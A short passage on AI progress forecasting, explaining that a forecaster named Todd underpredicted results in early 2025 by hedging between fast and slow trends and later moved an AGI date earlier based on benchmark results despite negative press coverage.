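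Todd's explanation is simpler. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a result halfway between the fast and slow trends. The fast trend continued, so many separate forecasts were too low for the same reason. Hedging was still a reasonable response to the uncertainty.

Todd had corrected this by the end of 2025. Todd was the only named forecaster in the record whose AGI date moved earlier that year, while much of the press was calling AI a disappointment. That coverage would have pushed the date later, so benchmark results explain the revision better than publicity does.
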